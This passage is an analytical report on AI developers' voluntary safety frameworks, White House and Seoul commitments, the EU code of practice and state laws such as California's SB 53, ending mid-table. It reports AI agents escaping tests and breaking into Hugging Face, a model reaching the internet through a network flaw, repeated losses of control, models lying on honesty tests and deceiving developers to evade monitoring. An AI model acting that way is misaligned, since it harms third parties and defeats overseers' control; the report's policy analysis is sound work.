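The developer then tests its models for that ability. In one kind of test described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10% of the unaided group and 25% of the aided group finished, someone would still have to decide whether that counts as significant help, because the policy sets no numerical threshold.

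If the model is over the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's include software that blocks dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief could use the weights to run the model without restrictions.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own lapses under the first version of its voluntary safety policy, and the list is still online (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic prompting techniques that bring out a model's full ability, which can make a model look safer than it is. In one field the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It also changed the rules, extending the testing interval from three months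 to six and dropping the fixed margin. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders could hardly have compiled it, but a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by changing them.

### Who decides inside the company

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Misuse, misaligned AI and automated AI research |
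| Effect of crossing a threshold | Company's own planned safeguards, plus analysis in a public Risk Report | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | An internal body must approve a safety case before broad release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal review bodies |
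| Who may change the text | Board, after consulting a trust | Company leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | The company |

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, describes Google DeepMind's approval step. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum approves model releases. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

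Anthropic has the closest equivalent to a ratification right. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve the choice of external reviewers. Both the trust and the board must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. However, the company consults the trust on changes to the policy itself but does not need its approval.

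### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress that October and said it was developing what became its Preparedness Framework.

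If a company broke a commitment, the government could criticise it or ask Congress to pass a law. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive their customers. It might have treated a false safety promise as deception, but it never brought such a case over these commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Four more companies signed later. Eight of the 20 were still missing from METR's December 2025 count of published frameworks.

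The governments at the Seoul summit kept no power to penalise companies that broke their commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and no penalty followed.

The newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has the same weakness. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, it relies on industry self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. The Accord has had some visible effect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments, and it cites the Accord's pledge to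 work with outside auditors. But Anthropic had already made a similar promise earlier in September.

### What the scores measure

In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have had good security and published nothing about it, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise.

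In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes grades for AI companies that cover their conduct as well as their documents. That same month, its experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−.

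These studies mostly measure how strict or open the companies are, and none shows whether the frameworks reduced harm. All three also predate the 2026 revisions. Anthropic's rewrite that February shows why a score can mislead, since a company can improve its compliance by promising less.

### What the companies changed

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Looser |
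| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its unilateral promise to stop without adequate safeguards, adds regular Risk Reports | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Security against misuse now covers insider threats and well-resourced non-state attackers | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Trust can demand external reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
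| July 2026 | Anthropic | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, but the company must disclose redactions | Mixed |
| August–November 2026 | OpenAI | No live internet access in frontier training, safety reviews between stages | Tighter |

Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard was small, but its timing suited the company. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying the standard for the first time, to a new model. The company reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from the few employees able to steal one.

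The February 2026 rewrite went much further. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had summed this up in 2024 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include the strongest protections, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

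Anthropic argues that the risk depends on every developer. If the careful ones stop, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. This is the defection problem again, described by a company that faces it. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had ever had to stop while others continued, but by its own account this had not yet happened.

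*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep. It also raises the concern that rivals will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

Outsiders got more information in return for the lost promise. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It met at least one goal three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which records that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards.

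Developers also now make some promises in documents that the law does not cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers legal requirements, while its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise handles California's requirements in a separate document. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that this document is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos.

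### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's 2025 clause lets it relax a requirement if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception in a footnote since 2024. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind states that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

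Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second situation, it must match those competitors' safeguards. If even one close competitor cannot make that case, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. Each additional company at the frontier makes the second promise less likely to apply, just as a sanction is less likely to be imposed when more authorities must agree to it.

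Both promises also depend on what counts as "highly capable". Anthropic's definition is based on automated research and is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to having nine times as much computing power, a year at double the pace is equivalent to having 81 times as much.

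Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July text makes explicit that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. That autumn, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. The estimate's range is wide enough for Anthropic to disagree in good faith, but Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and crossing it would bring new duties, including an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report.

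### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that a developer will make large sacrifices without a legal order. In July, its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. On August 7, the company determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its framework calls for safeguards during development. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). New monitoring increased the computing needed for the activity it covered by an estimated 20%.

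eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it. In late September it published early guidelines for the evidence a team should have before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

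OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the resulting system, in which a model moves from research to employee use to public release, with a safety review before each step. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

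The post also disclosed a failure on September 20. A research model used a flaw in the network's address system to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI decides when each of these reviews has gone well enough. The post is also vague about oversight. It says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The August pause followed an attack on another company, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a danger that nobody outside OpenAI had noticed.

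### A shared limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, propose that developers address the problem of careless rivals by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

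Their complaint describes a real difficulty. Suppose two companies each get 6 if both slow down and 2 if both race. A company that slows down alone gets 0, and its rival gets 5. If a company thinks the other will slow down with probability $q$, it does so too when

$$6q \ge 5q + 2(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Letting each company check on the other can raise $q$ and make restraint possible. But if racing alone is worth 8, each company will race even if it is certain the other won't. The agreement then needs a penalty of more than 2 for racing, and the proposal has none.

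For the measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. If it gives the correct token $i$ the probability $p_i$, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

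$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

OpenAI's score, where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for its latest models. With natural logarithms, that means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki argues that this one score has tracked the arrival of very different abilities, most recently in mathematics and cybersecurity.

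On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied by publishing the company's own figures and pointing out what the measure misses. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, using an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining score (lower is better) | Capability index |
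|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could game the number, and that a cap on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can train a model to cheat. He would rather combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

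This is a strong argument against using perplexity as the only limit, but OpenAI did not propose that. Kaplan's examples also come from a period when most of OpenAI's progress came after pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may work better for the next models than for those in the table. Comparing companies is harder because developers use different texts and split them into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief says the scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

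OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki proposed industry limits on AI tied to a perplexity metric, but he did not specify the first limit. As International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out, the plan also leaves open which safety milestone companies would have to reach before exceeding that limit and who would verify that they had reached it. By early December the two companies had exchanged data and criticism, which is more than rivals usually share, but neither had agreed to a limit.

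Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It still accepts that a delay took place, because Anthropic also reported one in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investor protection law therefore provided some assurance that no AI law did.

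### Did promises follow the prospect of a law?

Segerson and Miceli's model predicts that companies promise more when legislation looks more likely, and some of the dates fit. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023, while Congress was holding hearings on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety frameworks in the spring of 2025, after President Trump had revoked the main federal order on AI safety. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won Congress in November 2026 by more than anyone had predicted, and within four weeks both companies had proposed plans to slow development.

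The timing of other changes fits poorly with the idea that the threat of regulation strengthens voluntary commitments. Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise in February 2026, weeks after California's law took effect. A law that makes companies follow their published frameworks gives them a reason to publish weaker ones, so companies might strengthen their frameworks as such a law approaches and weaken them once it takes effect. OpenAI took its most expensive steps in August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack and three months before the election. The attack explains those steps better than the threat of regulation does, although federal officials had also begun to intervene in model releases that summer.

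Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a more flexible one 16 days after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill on September 29, 2024. The timing is weak evidence that the veto prompted the change, because a full rewrite probably takes longer than 16 days and Anthropic's list of lapses shows that it had practical reasons to want one.

Some AI companies cooperate with government even when it says it is not threatening to regulate them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is developing technical best practice with the companies, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explicitly disavows any aim to mandate requirements. OpenAI promises to work on common standards "with or without government support". Companies may mean such statements, but they also have an interest in showing legislators that a law is unnecessary.

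The leading developers sell in the same markets and face the same legislatures, so, as in the plastics and paper cases, there is no unthreatened company to compare them with. The threat may therefore explain the timing, but so may accidents, rapid progress in AI, or Anthropic's stock market listing in November. A sudden fall in the chance of a law would be more informative. A federal bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override a veto. If a veto stood and the companies then dropped their delays and reviews within months, with no change in the models' dangers, that would be much stronger evidence that the threat had made them keep those promises.

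## European and state laws behind AI safety frameworks

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. In California it now risks a civil penalty, and New York will add its own penalty in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in stages. None of the three states can reject a framework for being too weak. The European Union has more power, because it can assess the code of practice that many developers rely on and write common rules if the code falls short. Like the states, though, it leaves each company to draft its own framework.

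| Government's right | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the text | The shared code only | None | None | None |
| Write rules instead | Common rules if the code fails | None | A rulemaking power, so far untested | None |
| Inspect | Documents, and its own tests of the model | Company reports and subpoenas | Company reports and subpoenas | Company reports, and outside audits from 2028 |
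| Punish | Breach of the Act's duties | Breach of the company's own framework | Breach of the company's own framework | Breach of the company's own framework |

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act of 2024 covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) in the EU. Its strictest rules for these companies are for models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act contains little detail on how to do this, and Article 56 leaves the rest to a code of practice.

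The AI Office, part of the European Commission, organised the drafting of the code, which 13 independent experts wrote. More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others could comment, and model developers had their own workshops with the experts. The code still relies heavily on self-regulation, because its safety chapter requires each signatory to write a framework, define its own risk levels and decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

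Article 56 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let the EU ratify the code of practice or substitute its own rules. The AI Office and a board of member states' representatives had to assess whether the code covered the Act's duties. The Commission could then approve the code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. If the code was not ready by August 2, 2025, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could issue common rules instead. Either step required an implementing act, a binding measure that needs the backing of a committee of member states but no new vote in the European Parliament. This makes the threat of substitution more credible than a promise to propose a law.

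The experts missed their first deadline, in May 2025, and the Commission published the code on July 10. The Commission and the board declared the code adequate on August 1, one day before the Commission would have gained the right to issue its own rules in place of a missing code. That deadline may have helped get the code finished, but developers also had their own reasons to want it by August 2, when the Act's duties for new models began.

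A finding of adequacy has a weaker effect than general validity would. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others can use another method. About two dozen companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

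Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act, so it has to show the Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code, and warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information. The code therefore works as a benchmark even for a company that rejected it. A company that thinks a particular measure is pointless can propose a different one, but must justify it.

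Signatories send the AI Office their frameworks, along with a report on each new model with systemic risk. They can release the model without waiting for the office's approval, but the office can object afterwards. It can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can order a company to add safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

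The EU can fine a developer for breaching the Act even if the developer follows its own framework, when that framework fails to deal with serious risks. Developers also have less room than under state laws to argue that a risk is outside the rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European approaches, finds that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law. The EU rules include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, for example, while the state laws count only disasters with many casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

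Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models. Four months later, it is too early to judge these powers by the number of fines, especially since the AI Office said it would first help signatories comply.

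### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is the model for the New York and Illinois laws. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

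All three states require these large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They also require a report on each new model, including a summary of the tests for catastrophic risk. The authorities also receive summaries about models companies use only internally, which matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
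|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

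The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, and the Illinois dates come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's deadlines and penalty come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The duty to have a framework in Illinois may begin later than the law's effective date, because the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the bill's final passage, also delays that duty until 2028.

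New York comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Illinois's engrossed bill has the same requirement, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file. But the statement covers matters such as who owns the company and whom to contact, so a developer with a poor framework could complete it as easily as one with a good framework.

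New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has a section on rulemaking power. If officials use this power to specify what a framework must contain, it could become a limited substitution right. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts of California's law included a similar power, letting the attorney general write rules on the law's definitions, but the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

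California and New York weakened other powers in their AI bills. The remaining purpose of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is mainly to "create more transparency". Late amendments cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. CSIS adds that legislators introduced a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. New York's original bill set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, opposed. The amended law's penalties are a tenth as large. As in Glachant's model, weakening the law also weakened the punishment for breaking a promise.

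One of California's late amendments limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which may have removed the cases that regulators most need to hear about. Under the definition in Illinois's bill, which closely follows California's, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers but injured nobody, its developer could argue that it need not report the escape, even though such a warning could help prevent a worse escape.

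### A reason to promise less

No state can reject a framework, so a company can avoid a penalty either by following its framework or by committing to less in it.

Suppose that including a promise in the legally binding framework is worth $b$ to the company in trust from customers, staff and officials. The company thinks it will later want to break the promise with probability $q$, and that the state would prove the breach with probability $d$. If the penalty is $F$, including the promise pays only when

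$$b \ge q\,d\,F.$$

If we invent values of 20% for $q$ and 50% for $d$, California's maximum fine of $1 million gives an expected penalty of $100,000. No company earning billions would rewrite its safety policy to save that. A $600 million maximum would raise the expected penalty to $60 million, and the company's lawyers would have good reason to delete every promise they were unsure about. Raising the fine could therefore weaken frameworks unless the state also set a minimum standard for their content.

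Companies can also keep $b$ and avoid most of the penalty by making the promise in a separate, voluntary document, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Anthropic published its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect, according to Gallagher's post *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies. The framework has risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

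The fine is too small to explain this behaviour by itself. A finding of breach could also lead to bad publicity, investor lawsuits or a court order, any of which might cost far more than $1 million. Or the companies may want to change their voluntary policies without a lawyer checking every line. The documents with the most detailed commitments are not the ones that state officials can most easily enforce.

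Even if a company doesn't change the text of its safety framework, it can change how it interprets its test results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, wrote that the old rules created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But a law that attaches penalties to the same rules would increase the pressure.

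Supporters of the state laws reply that even a thin framework is public, so researchers, reporters and rivals can criticise it. They add that the Illinois bill requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and that California has a similar rule. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, also defends mandatory transparency as a way to learn about the risks before legislators settle on stricter requirements.

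The law also covers some aspects of voluntary promises. The Illinois bill and SB 53 both ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements, in any setting, about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that advertised a strict voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it could break that rule, although both states exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. The ban does not stop a company from openly relaxing its policy.

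Under the Illinois bill, a developer's duties add to those it has under other laws, so following a thin framework is no general defence if a model hurts someone, and a court could still find the developer careless. This liability gives a company a reason to have good safeguards, but it also discourages written promises, because the injured person's lawyers would quote them in court.

Audits would make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework unnoticed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists mandatory outside audits among the differences between Illinois's law and those of California and New York. Under the engrossed bill, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure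 from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. The company then publishes a redacted report.

The audits do not begin until 2028, however, and if a company follows a modest framework, an auditor checking its compliance will find little to criticise. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness after it introduced certification. State officials may also see less than the auditor, because the bill lets the company redact the copy they receive.

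Until then, states depend on what companies report and what leaks out. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on reporters, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but its description largely fits the first year of SB 53.

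### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog, made the first prominent allegation within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions), and that OpenAI had not put all of them in place before release. OpenAI denied the claim, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

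According to Gallagher, OpenAI said that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure this ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text.

OpenAI's reading is odd, because a condition that the company cannot reliably measure might never trigger the safeguards. But companies often write unclear rules by accident, and a court might hesitate to punish one for choosing the more convenient of two readings. An official with a ratification right could have asked OpenAI to clarify the passage before it mattered. Under SB 53, the attorney general must decide after the model's release whether the breach is clear enough to take to court.

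Google faced a similar complaint that month. It had promised in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in a model's performance. An update to its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, and the Midas Project asked where the new evaluations were. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It then said that extra tests had shown the update was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may well have tested the update properly, but outsiders could not check during that week.

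A case from August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, shows that a company can dispute whether a threshold applies even when the number is clear. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold did not apply to models built for coding. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

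These accounts come mainly from an organisation that looks for violations, and none has led to a court ruling that a company broke its framework. But they show how much depends on who interprets the framework, since in each dispute the company interpreted it first and could keep selling the model while others disagreed.

### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fifteen states demanded an explanation from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16.

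International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims that do not depend on SB 53. The first uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, an old legal concept for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The state argues that the danger from OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value.

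According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure does not mean there were 80 separate attacks on outsiders. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and calls the Hugging Face break-in "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

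OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him saying that the company's response included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He has a point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that in September Bonta said his office was also looking at Anthropic. But the fact that a danger is common in the industry doesn't show whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions against it.

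The case is at an early stage. When International Business Times UK reported on the complaint, the day after Bonta filed it, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for one breach of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person who saw a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and is seeking orders that would change how the company works.

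Those orders could matter more than the money. A judge might require particular safeguards for testing, a power SB 53 gives to no California official. The court would in effect be writing safety rules for one company, long after the incident and with less technical knowledge than an expert agency could have. OpenAI's competitors would surely read the decision, but it would not bind them.

The investigation also showed the limits of California's power to inspect. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that California alleged in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. If the state is right, its lawyers had to sue OpenAI before they knew how serious the problem was. The European Commission,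 by contrast, can fine a developer for withholding information and can ask to test its model.

California also has influence over OpenAI that does not come from AI law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, was among the officials who had to approve the company's corporate restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes a binding agreement under which an internal committee must review each model's safety and security. Bonta could withhold his approval, and he got specific commitments in return for it. The state had this leverage only because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to reorganise, so it could not use the same leverage against most other developers.

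### Fines and staff

Gallagher cites a figure of nearly $20 billion for Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty, about every 26 minutes. The same penalty would be a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue, but even at the $500 million threshold it is only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

| Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion in revenue | Time to earn it |
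|---|---|---|
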